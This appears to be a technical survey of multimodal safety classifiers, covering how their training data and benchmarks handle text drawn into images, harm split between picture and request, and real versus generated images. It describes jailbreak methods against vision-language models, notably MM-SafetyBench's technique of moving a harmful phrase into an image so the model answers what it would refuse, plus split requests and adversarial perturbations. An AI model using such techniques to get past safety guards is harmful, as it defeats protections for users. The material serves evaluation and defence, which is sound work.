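A guard needs training images with legible text to learn to read harmful requests in pictures. These images are easy to make, because a short program can draw any sentence onto a background, but it is harder to vary how the text looks. A guard trained only on black print on white may miss the same words in handwriting, on a road sign or in a chat screenshot.

Translating the typed request leaves the words in the picture in the original language, so for examples in another language a developer has to redraw the picture too. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that did this for a test. It translated the questions and drawn words of an existing benchmark into 12 languages, checked the translations, and drew the new words into the images. A developer could make training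 images the same way.

The words must also stay legible after the guard resizes the image. Suppose a screenshot of a threatening message is correctly labeled "unsafe", but the guard shrinks it until the words blur. The shrunken image looks like any other page of text, so the guard learns that pages of text are unsafe. Low resolution can therefore cause false alarms as well as misses.

Training on harmless pictures that contain text is the other way to protect against false alarms. These pictures work best when they look like the harmful ones, for example with the same font and background but a bread recipe in place of the threat. Scanned documents alone may not be enough. Nemotron 3.5 was trained on them and still flagged 6% of the harmless items in a document test.

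Labeling is the hard part for captions and for pictures paired with requests, because the person or model assigning the label needs the whole example. Harmless counterparts help here too, such as the sick-note request paired with a gym membership form.

### How MM-SafetyBench builds its images

MM-SafetyBench, one of NVIDIA's test sets, is a common test for text in images. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built it to find out whether a picture could get a vision-language model to answer a request that it should decline. They made the items in four steps:

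1. GPT-4 wrote questions in 13 areas, such as fraud, hate speech and health advice. Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and any question that GPT-4 itself answered precisely.
2. GPT-4 picked out the key phrase in each question. In a mild invented example, "Explain how to make a fake parking permit", the phrase would be "fake parking permit".
3. Each phrase became three pictures. Stable Diffusion XL generated a photo-like scene of it, a short program drew it in black letters on white, and a third picture put the scene above the drawn phrase.
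4. The typed question changed to refer to the picture instead of containing the phrase. In the example, it would ask how to make the item in the picture.

This gives 1,680 questions with three pictures each, or 5,040 pairs. The items with drawn text split one request between the picture and the typed question, and the items with only a generated scene combine it with a vague request. None of them tests captions like the one on the school photograph. The words in the third type of picture, which looks like a meme, only name what the scene shows.

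Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested 12 models on the questions. The table shows how often one of them, LLaVA-1.5 7B, gave an answer that counted as unsafe. The averages are calculated from the results for each area.

| What the model received | Eight areas of clear harm | Five areas of politics and professional advice |
|---|---|---|
| The full question, no picture | 11% | 88% |
| A vague question and a generated scene | 16% | 92% |
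| A vague question and the drawn phrase | 55% | 98% |
| A vague question, the scene and the phrase | 56% | 99% |

In the areas of clear harm, nearly all the increase came from the drawn phrase, and adding a scene made almost no difference. The model could read the phrase, but its tendency to refuse typed requests didn't carry over to words in a picture. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers usually train the part of the model that connects images to language without safety examples.

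In the other five areas, the model answered most questions even without a picture, so those items reveal little about the effect of images.

A guard has to read text in images at least as well as the model it protects. Otherwise it can let through an instruction that the model can read but the guard can't.

### What a score on MM-SafetyBench can prove

In a comparison of guards, *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 0.966 for ShieldGemma 2 on MM-SafetyBench. Because the set has no harmless items, this corresponds to a recall of 93%. That is surprisingly high for a guard whose developers exclude harm from text overlays, and the 8-billion-parameter version of SingGuard reaches only 79%. ShieldGemma 2 may have recognised the harm, or it may have flagged nearly everything in an unfamiliar format. Its F1 in the same comparison was only 0.70 on VLGuard, which includes harmless items. Testing it on harmless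 phrases in the same black letters would help to decide between the two explanations.

A single score also hides which pictures a guard handles. One third of the items have no drawn text at all. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3.5 caught 55% of the items, and very different guards could get that result:

| Hypothetical guard | Drawn phrase | Scene and phrase | Scene only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
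| Reads well but ignores scenes | 80% | 80% | 5% | 55% |
| Recognises scenes but reads badly | 35% | 35% | 95% | 55% |

Separate scores for the three kinds of picture would tell them apart.

The wording of the questions is another problem. According to *VLSBench* (2024), most items share a pattern, "the image shows", that text-only safety data lack. A guard trained on similar questions could learn to flag the pattern itself. *SingGuard* similarly warns that guards trained on jailbreak templates can get very high scores on this kind of benchmark, and that the total score may not show how closely they have fitted the templates.

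The drawn text is also unusually large. Each line is 90 pixels high on a picture 1,024 pixels wide. When a one-line phrase sits below a generated scene, the whole picture is 1,204 pixels high, so the line takes up about 7.5% of the height. On a screenshot with 50 lines of text, each line takes up 2%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) model card gives an input size of 896 × 896 pixels, the same size NVIDIA gives for Nemotron 3. The next table compares this size with the two conflicting sizes Meta has published for Llama Guard 3 Vision, assuming the guard fits the whole picture into a square.

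| Height of the guard's input | Height of a benchmark line | Height of a screenshot line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,120 pixels (Llama Guard 3 Vision, from Chi and colleagues) | 84 pixels | 22 pixels |
| 896 pixels (both Nemotron guards) | 67 pixels | 18 pixels |
| 224 pixels (Llama Guard 3 Vision, from Meta's model card) | 17 pixels | 4 pixels |

The phrase in MM-SafetyBench is probably readable at all three sizes, but the screenshot is not readable at the smallest. A guard could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail on ordinary screenshots.

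The pictures with only a drawn phrase have the opposite problem. A one-line phrase produces a strip of 1,024 × 180 pixels. If a guard stretches the strip into a square without adding a border, the letters become nearly six times as tall relative to their width, which may cause the guard to miss the phrase.

Low scores are easier to interpret, at least where the harm is clear. A guard that passes a request for malware because the word "malware" is in the picture has failed, whatever the reason. But if the model that answers the question misreads the phrase, it may give an irrelevant reply, which counts as safe. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found such cases and added a second measure, the share of questions that the model refused.

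### What the developers document

Developers' accounts differ in whether they mention training on such examples, testing on them, both or neither. The table also includes three guards from research groups, GuardReasoner-VL, ProGuard and SingGuard, the last from the Chinese company Ant Group. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ProGuard to name kinds of harm missing from its policy.

| Guard | Text in images | Combined harm |
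|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | Harm from text overlays out of scope | Out of scope |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and 4 | Not mentioned | Trained on images with requests and replies |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Trained on documents; tested on drawn text | Trained on images with requests and replies |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Trained on memes; drawn text not a separate category | Trained on memes and on images with requests |
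| ProGuard | Not mentioned | Trained on images with requests |
| SingGuard | Tested on drawn text; not named in its training data | Trained and tested on requests split between image and text |

A training set that pairs images with requests may still lack examples of harm that comes only from the combination, because the image or the request in each harmful pair may be harmful alone. None of these developers reports how many training examples contain an image and a request that are each harmless on their own.

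Google is the most explicit about what its guard does not cover. *ShieldGemma 2* lists images with text overlays among its limitations, because text can make an otherwise harmless image unsafe. It also excludes conversations that mix text and images. The school photograph and the sick note are therefore outside the guard's intended use.

The sticky note is a less clear case. Google's policy on dangerous content prohibits images that facilitate harmful activities and gives "instructions for suicide" as an example. Such instructions would usually be in words, so the policy covers at least some harmful text. But Google does not describe any training images made to cover such text, so an operator shouldn't assume that the guard can enforce that part of the policy.

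Meta does not list text in images as a training category in its paper or its model cards. The card for the newer guard, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes added multi-image and multilingual examples, but none with drawn text. Some of the training images may well contain signs or captions, since Meta collected images for human-written prompts. Without a count or a separate test, nobody outside Meta can tell whether there were enough to train the guard to recognize text in images.

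Chi and colleagues recommend limiting image access in safety-critical applications, or adding a text-only safeguard to the image-based one. A text-only safeguard would not catch the sticky note unless the system also transcribed it, because the safeguard would otherwise receive only "Please answer this".

NVIDIA's training data includes scanned documents and pictures of plain text. NVIDIA also used models to create jailbreak prompts or images, but it does not say whether these images contain words. It tested its guards on text drawn into images as well. On FigStep, Nemotron 3 missed about a quarter of the drawn instructions.

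NVIDIA's annotators judged the prompt, image and reply together, so their labels could reflect harm from the combination, but NVIDIA does not report how often judging them together changed the label.

NVIDIA also says Nemotron 3 can interpret text in images across languages, but it gives little evidence for this. It used Google Translate to translate the human-annotated examples, but does not mention redrawing the words inside the images. Nor does it report scores by language for text drawn into images. The guard may have inherited the ability from Gemma 3, which supports more than 140 languages.

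### Merged examples in GuardReasoner-VL

In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) assembled 123,096 training examples: 63,799 of text, 13,267 of images and 46,030 of images with text. The images come from five collections, two of which consist of hateful and political memes. The guard therefore trained on harmful captions drawn into images, although drawn text is not a separate category.

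GPT-4o received the ground-truth labels for each example and wrote an explanation, with instructions to reach the conclusion in the labels without mentioning them. This keeps the explanations consistent with the labels, but if a label misses a harm that comes from a combination, GPT-4o will argue that the example is harmless.

Liu, Zhai and colleagues then gathered examples that the guard had got wrong in four attempts out of four. They merged random pairs of these by joining the texts and combining the pictures, and labelled each result with a simple rule:

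- If either original was harmful, the merged example is harmful.
- If both originals were harmless, the merged example is harmless.

This should teach a guard to find a harmful picture or sentence among harmless material. But the rule fails for combined harm, where two harmless parts make a harmful whole. If the method merged a picture of the sick-note form with a request to fill it in, the result would be labelled harmless. Random pairs will rarely combine into something harmful, so most of the labels are probably right. Still, every merged example supports the idea that a guard can judge the parts separately.

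Merged examples made up 20% of the 12,000 examples in the final stage of training, or about 2,400. Some of these may not have included a picture, since the original pool also contained text-only examples.

When Liu, Zhai and colleagues left out the merged examples, the guard's F1 on prompt classification was lower. The result doesn't show whether merging helped with text in images or with combined harm, because they did not test these separately. If they averaged the scores as in their main results, about 52% of the weight came from prompts with no image.

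A successor, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), added VLSBench, VLGuard and other collections to the training data. VLSBench's requests do not reveal what is harmful in the picture, so a guard can't classify them from the text alone. This makes VLSBench useful for training a guard to look at the picture, but the harm is often in the picture itself and not only in its combination with the text. The paper does not describe merging examples for this guard.

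### Harmful and harmless pairs from different sources in ProGuard

ProGuard's training set has 30,000 images with text, 27,954 images alone and 29,070 texts. Yu and colleagues balanced these groups because earlier guards had trained mostly on text and did worse on images.

The 30,000 pairs are balanced overall, but they have a weakness because the safe and unsafe pairs come from different datasets. The unsafe pairs come from BeaverTails-V, where every request is unsafe. Yu and colleagues used LLaVA-CC3M-Pretrain, a dataset for teaching models to connect pictures with text, for the safe pairs. Its requests typically ask for a short description of the picture.

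A guard could separate the two sources by their style without learning how the picture and request interact. If all the safe requests ask for a description and none of the unsafe ones do, the guard could learn to flag "Fill this in for me with Monday's date" even when the picture shows a gym form. Adding harmless requests written in the style of BeaverTails-V would make this shortcut less useful.

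Three models voted on the category of each unsafe example, and at least two agreed on 93.3% of the pairs. People checked 300 examples from across the whole dataset and agreed with the majority vote more than 90% of the time. The votes decided only the category of harm, and the safe and unsafe labels came from the original datasets. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the pairs teach a classifier to recognize harm that comes from a combination.

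ProGuard takes some of its images from GuardReasoner-VL's collection, so its data may include some memes. Yu and colleagues do not mention text drawn into images when they describe the data, and none of the tests they list is designed for it.

### Split requests in SingGuard

SingGuard's training data come closest to the sick-note case. Its developers split a harmful intention between a picture and a text so that each looked harmless alone. They also paired harmless text with both harmful and harmless pictures, which makes it harder for a guard to rely on one part.

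The full training set has about 600,000 examples with images and 2.5 million with text only. *SingGuard* does not report how many of the 600,000 are split requests. It describes translating the text-only material into more languages, but not drawing the translated words into images.

Models also filtered the synthetic examples, keeping each only if its new label matched the intended label. This removes failed attempts in which the two parts aren't harmful together. It also removes successful examples that the labelling models mislabel, which are the ones a guard most needs in its training data.

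The developers' own benchmark includes a set of attacks with split requests, text drawn into images, and pictures cut into shuffled pieces. The table shows results for several guards, including LLaVAShield, which another group designed for long conversations with images. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 36% of the examples are harmful.

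| Model | Harmful examples caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard 2B | 92% | 5% |
| SingGuard 4B | 67% | 7% |
| SingGuard 8B | 92% | 6% |
| LLaVAShield 7B | 98% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68% | 4% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without guard training | 27% | 1% |

Unlike MM-SafetyBench, this test penalises a guard that flags too much. LLaVAShield caught the most attacks but also flagged more than a third of the harmless examples. The two best SingGuard models caught almost as many attacks with far fewer false alarms.

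The comparison favours SingGuard because its developers used the same basic method to split requests in the training data and the test. Llama Guard 4 caught 68%, even though Meta mentions no training on drawn text. Because the results combine the different attacks, the total doesn't show whether it read the words or did well on the other attacks.

Oddly, SingGuard's 4B model caught far fewer attacks than the smaller 2B model. One possible reason is that the 2B model had an extra training stage in which it learned from the 8B model's predictions, a step that *SingGuard* describes only for the 2B model.

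The developers also compared quick answers with a slower mode in which the guard checks each rule in writing. They recommend the slower mode for harm that a guard has to infer from an image and text together. Across eight multimodal benchmarks, it raised the average F1 only from 0.902 to 0.910, while the time per example rose from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. The gain could be larger for split requests, since most of those benchmarks are not about them.

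*SingGuard* reports no version trained without the split requests. Its experiments compare stages of training, quick and slow answers, and the 2B model with and without the extra stage. The split requests may explain the high scores on attacks, but the roughly 600,000 other image examples, the text data and the later training could all have contributed.

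## How the guards perform on images from other sources

A guard trained on photographs or on generated pictures may have to judge the other kind. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight image classifiers on both. They used the same 158 phrases about harm to search for real images in the web dataset LAION-5B and generated ones in Lexica, an online gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion.

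Three of the researchers labelled the results under the 11 categories of an early OpenAI policy for DALL·E. Two of them judged each image, and the third settled disagreements. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | LAION-5B (real) | Lexica (generated) |
|---|---|---|
| Images found | 5,815 | 7,117 |
| Discarded as unclear | 755 (13%) | 2,031 (29%) |
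| Harmful | 1,832 | 2,216 |
| Harmless | 3,228 | 2,870 |
| Harmful share of the images kept | 36% | 44% |

Discarding unclear images removed far more of the generated images than of the real ones. The generated images that remain are probably easier to classify than those a guard receives in use.

The generated images are noisier and have higher entropy than the real ones, meaning their pixel values vary more. Their CLIP-style embeddings also form a separate cluster, so the same search phrases probably returned different subjects for the two groups. A difference in scores between the groups can therefore come from what the images show as well as from how they were made.

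### Scores on real and generated images

The clearest comparison is for sexual content, which seven of the eight classifiers cover. Six are in the table.

| Classifier | Safety training images | F1 on real images (%) | F1 on generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 78.3 | 67.8 |
| NudeNet | Real | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | None listed | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| MultiHeaded | 800 generated images | 69.2 | 81.5 |
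| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 67.4 | 86.6 |

The two classifiers trained on real images did worse on generated ones, and the one trained on generated images did better. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training and test images. But LLaVA, an open vision-language model with no special training for the task, gained 19 points on the generated images, so some of them may have been easier to classify.

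Results in other categories also complicate the explanation. Q16, another classifier trained only on real images, scored lower on generated images in five categories and higher in four. Its F1 fell from 64.1% to 33.6% on hate but rose from 63.0% to 83.6% on shocking images. GPT-4V's overall score hardly changed (71.2% and 70.7%), but it fell by 30 points on hate and rose by 30 on political images.

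The share of harmful images also differs between the two groups, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 53% on the real images and 61% on the generated ones. LLaVA's overall F1 on the real images was 42.6%, worse than flagging everything.

### Oil paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues grouped the images that the classifiers got wrong to find out what caused the errors. Artistic styles and grids of several small pictures in one image were common among the misclassified generated images.

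Qu and colleagues then tested these features on photographs that classifiers trained on real images had judged correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each photograph as an oil painting at six strengths, and they also arranged each photograph into grids of 4, 9 and 16 parts. After removing repainted images whose content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid became larger.

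This test is better evidence than the main comparison because the harmful content stays the same. But the sample is small, and every original photograph was classified correctly, so almost any change could only lower the score. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of traces left by an image generator. An ordinary photo collage or a photograph of a real oil painting might cause the same mistakes, and a classifier might do quite well on generated images that look like plain photographs.

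Qu and colleagues also altered images slightly to mislead the classifiers, and averaged the results over random noise and three kinds of attack. Six of the seven classifiers were easier to mislead on generated images than on real ones. MultiHeaded had the largest drop, from 50.7% correct on real images to 40.8% on generated ones. It was trained only on generated images, so a lack of them in training can't explain the drop.

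### PerspectiveVision and LlavaGuard

Qu and colleagues used about 8,100 of their real and generated images to fine-tune LLaVA into a guard called PerspectiveVision. They sometimes left the violated category out of the policy and changed the label to safe, as Meta did for the first Llama Guard.

On held-out images from UnsafeBench, PerspectiveVision had an F1 of 84.4%, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4V. The next table shows its results on five outside collections.

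| Collection | Contents | PerspectiveVision F1 (%) | GPT-4V F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMID | 2,941 real images with moral ratings | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| MultiHeaded's training set | 800 generated images | 67.5 | 57.7 |
| NudeNet's training set | 1,800 pornographic images | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Self-harm | 594 images of scars and hanging | 94.8 | 92.4 |
| Violent behaviour | 132 images | 90.8 | 92.1 |

The last three collections seem to contain only harmful images, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. On the first two, which are more informative, PerspectiveVision scored 17 to 29 points lower than on its own collection. Qu and colleagues report averages of 83.6% and 83.0% for the two models, but the plain averages of these five scores are 81.5% and 78.9%.

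UnsafeBench attributes PerspectiveVision's lead on the MultiHeaded images to the generated images in its training data. This is plausible, but the paper does not test a version trained without them. A simpler classifier, trained on the same images by adjusting CLIP's text prompts, scored only 50.0%, below GPT-4V, so generated training images alone were not enough to beat GPT-4V.

LlavaGuard is a useful comparison because its human-labelled collection is small, at 4,940 examples according to Wang and colleagues. Its images were the starting point for SafetyPairs, and Yu and colleagues describe the images they took from it as real. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the LlavaGuard model reached an F1 of 75.6% on the collection's test images. SafeAtlas Guard 8B reached 71.7%, although it trained on far more images.

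LlavaGuard lost its lead on images from outside its own collection. It scored 65.7% on HarmImageTest, which the developers of GuardReasoner-VL assembled from public collections, and *SingGuard* reports 57.8% for it on UnsafeBench. Like PerspectiveVision, it did better on new images from a collection it was trained on than on images from many other collections. These drops can't be attributed to image type alone, because the subjects and the labelling policy also change between collections.

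### Two comparisons from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested their own guard and several others on images without any request. The table also includes their results on VLGuard, where each image comes with a request.

| Guard, F1 (%) | HarmImageTest, image alone | LlavaGuard, image alone | VLGuard, image and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 63.9 |
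| Nemotron 3.5 | 49.5 | 43.0 | 88.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 62.4 | 67.1 | 89.8 |
| ProGuard 7B | 69.6 | 70.2 | 77.8 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 65.7 | 75.6 | 36.7 |
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 68.4 | 71.7 | 94.1 |

ProGuard had an advantage because it trained on images from both LlavaGuard and GuardReasoner-VL's collection, so neither image test came from a wholly new source for it. Wang and colleagues also gave their own guard an advantage by using validation data to choose a separate threshold for it on each test, while the other guards kept their built-in decisions. SafeAtlas Guard 8B still did not get the top score on either image test.

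Wang and colleagues also held back 1,000 of their own images as a test. Half count as harmful, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 67%. GuardReasoner-VL 7B scored 63.9% and Nemotron 3.5 only 27.2%. SafeAtlas Guard was trained on images from the same pipeline. Its 4B and 8B versions scored 77.0% and 73.5%, but its 2B version scored 50.0%, so such training does not guarantee a good result.

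*SingGuard* covers more kinds of harm, again using images alone.

| Model, F1 (%) | UnsafeBench | Nudity | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 43.2 | 82.8 | 65.0 | 0.25 | 71.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 48.5 | 84.9 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 61.5 | 67.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 53.2 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 66.7 | 73.9 |
| LlavaGuard | 57.8 | 87.3 | 65.9 | 91.6 | 67.1 | 99.1 |
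| GuardReasoner-VL | 84.2 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 80.9 | 85.2 |
| SingGuard 8B | 78.8 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no guard training | 48.0 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 54.3 | 82.8 |

SingGuard's developers ran this comparison with GPT-5.1 after training their guard on other images from some of the same collections, including UnsafeBench. The results therefore partly reflect familiarity with how those collections are labeled.

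Every model in the paper's table scored lower on UnsafeBench than on hateful memes, although the paper describes memes as the hardest test for every model. The paper also states that no model exceeds 87% on memes. That is true of the open models, but in the table GPT-5.1 scored 87.8% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.2%.

If UnsafeBench's test images have the same mix of safe and unsafe images as the full collection, a guard that flagged all of them would score about 57%. ShieldGemma 2, GPT-5.1 and both of Meta's guards score below that. The paper *ShieldGemma 2* presents Google's guard as suited to both real and generated images, but the guard's three policies don't cover UnsafeBench categories such as spam and deception. Google relabelled the UnsafeBench images under its own policies before using them.

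### Why Llama Guard 3 Vision scored zero

A guard can score zero and still recognise some harmful pictures. In *SingGuard*'s comparison, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 82.8% on nudity. LlavaGuard's categories include nudity and sexual content, so it should have caught at least some of those images too.

*No Safe Dose* used Llama Guard 3 Vision as one of four judges of generated images. For a model trained only on images that LlavaGuard had passed as safe, each judge flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the output, so Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged at least 9.2%. This shows that the guard can answer "unsafe" in some set-ups, though not that it flagged the right images.

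How each group ran the guard is therefore a likely cause of the zeros. Meta's guard takes a conversation as input, so a tester with only an image has to write a conversation that includes it. The result may depend on whether the user's message is empty or asks for a description of the image. Wang and colleagues used each guard's own output format, while SingGuard's developers ran every model through a common interface.

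Yu and colleagues also got 0.00 for Llama Guard 3 Vision on LlavaGuard's images. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both groups include researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and may have used similar code. But for Llama Guard 4, Yu and colleagues report 55.0%, three times the 18.3% in the other table.

Different definitions of F1 could explain that gap. Suppose 40% of the images are harmful, and a guard catches a tenth of them with no false alarms. Its F1 is 18% for the harmful images and 77% for the harmless ones, and the average weighted by the number of images is 53%. Yu and colleagues call their measure just "F1". They also report a higher score for Llama Guard 4 on OpenAI's text moderation test (84.8% rather than 73.9%), which would fit a weighted average.

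If the reported score is a weighted average, a zero means that none of the guard's answers counted as correct, for instance because the testing program couldn't read them. A guard that called every image safe would still score 45% in this example. Publishing a few raw outputs would show what happened.

### Training task, policy and image data

Set-up can't explain all the low scores. Nemotron 3.5 was set up well enough to score 88.2% on VLGuard, but it scored 43.0% on LlavaGuard's images. LlavaGuard scored 75.6% on its own images and 36.7% on VLGuard. Nemotron 3.5 was trained to judge requests and replies, while LlavaGuard was trained to judge images alone, and each did much better on the task it was trained for.

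The same explanation fits Meta's guards, which Meta says are not image classifiers. It would explain low scores on images alone, but not scores of exactly zero. It also fits the better scores of GuardReasoner-VL and ProGuard, which were both trained on thousands of images without requests.

The weapons test is the best evidence that policy also matters. In *SingGuard*'s comparison, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 82.8% on nudity and 0.25% on weapons. If it raised no false alarms on the weapons test, it caught only about one harmful image in 800. If the evaluation had generally failed to read the guard's answers, both scores would have been lower. None of Meta's categories prohibits a kind of picture in itself, so the guard may have applied Meta's policy correctly and still failed a test that used a stricter policy.

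But Llama Guard 4 scored 66.3% on weapons with much the same categories, so policy doesn't fully explain the near-zero score. Meta's guards receive their categories as text, so a tester could add a rule against pictures of weapons and rerun the test. If the score stayed near zero, the guard's training would be the more likely cause.

GPT-4V's F1 on UnsafeBench varied with its instructions. It was 61% when Qu and colleagues asked the model only to classify an image as safe or unsafe, 68% when they included the category definitions, and 71% when they also told it to forget its own definition of unsafe images. The much newer GPT-5.1 scored 54.3% in *SingGuard*'s comparison. It is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4V at recognising images, so much of the gap is probably due to differences in the instructions or in how it interpreted the policy.

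A shortage of training images is harder to test as an explanation. Meta used over 12 times as many examples for Llama Guard 3 Vision as LlavaGuard's collection contains, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the difference. Meta's images might still have included few weapons or scenes of violence. But its guards also lacked examples of images judged without a request, so the two causes can't be separated using the published scores. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 4 on a few thousand such examples would show how much their absence contributes.

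The two 2026 comparisons show large differences between guards, but neither reports separate scores for real and generated images. They therefore don't show whether a guard trained on generated images does worse on photographs.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would be to train the same guard several times, changing only the share of generated images in the training data, and compare the versions on real images. No group appears to have published such an experiment.

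*Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) describes 11 training mixtures for ordinary image recognition on each of three datasets, from entirely real to entirely generated in steps of ten percentage points. All the mixtures from one dataset are the same size. In the mixed sets, each class makes up the same share of the real images as of the generated ones, so a classifier can't use an image's source to predict its class. A guard experiment would need the same precaution for harmful and harmless images.

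*Data Safety* (2026) warns that classifiers trained with generated images may do worse on real ones after deployment. It used CIFAKE, which has 60,000 real images of everyday objects and animals and 60,000 imitations from an early version of Stable Diffusion. These images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so any drop in performance may be quite different in size for a guard that must recognise a wound or read a threat.

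*No Safe Dose* varied the source of training images in a safety experiment, but it trained image generators, not guards. All the training images had been classified as safe by LlavaGuard. LlavaGuard then flagged 23.1% of the pictures from the generator trained on real images and 16.6% of those from the generator trained on synthetic images. Because LlavaGuard both selected the training images and classified the results, the gap could partly reflect how it handles different kinds of picture. The real set was also smaller, at 1.5 million images compared with 7.9 million, although cutting the synthetic set to 769,000 images did not raise its rate.

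UnsafeBench could support a small guard experiment because it records the source of every image, and the same three people labelled the real and generated images under one policy. Researchers could take about 1,800 harmful and 2,800 harmless images from each source, set some aside for testing, and train a guard on each of several mixtures of the rest. They would also need to match the real and generated images by category, because otherwise a difference in subject could be mistaken for an effect of the generator.
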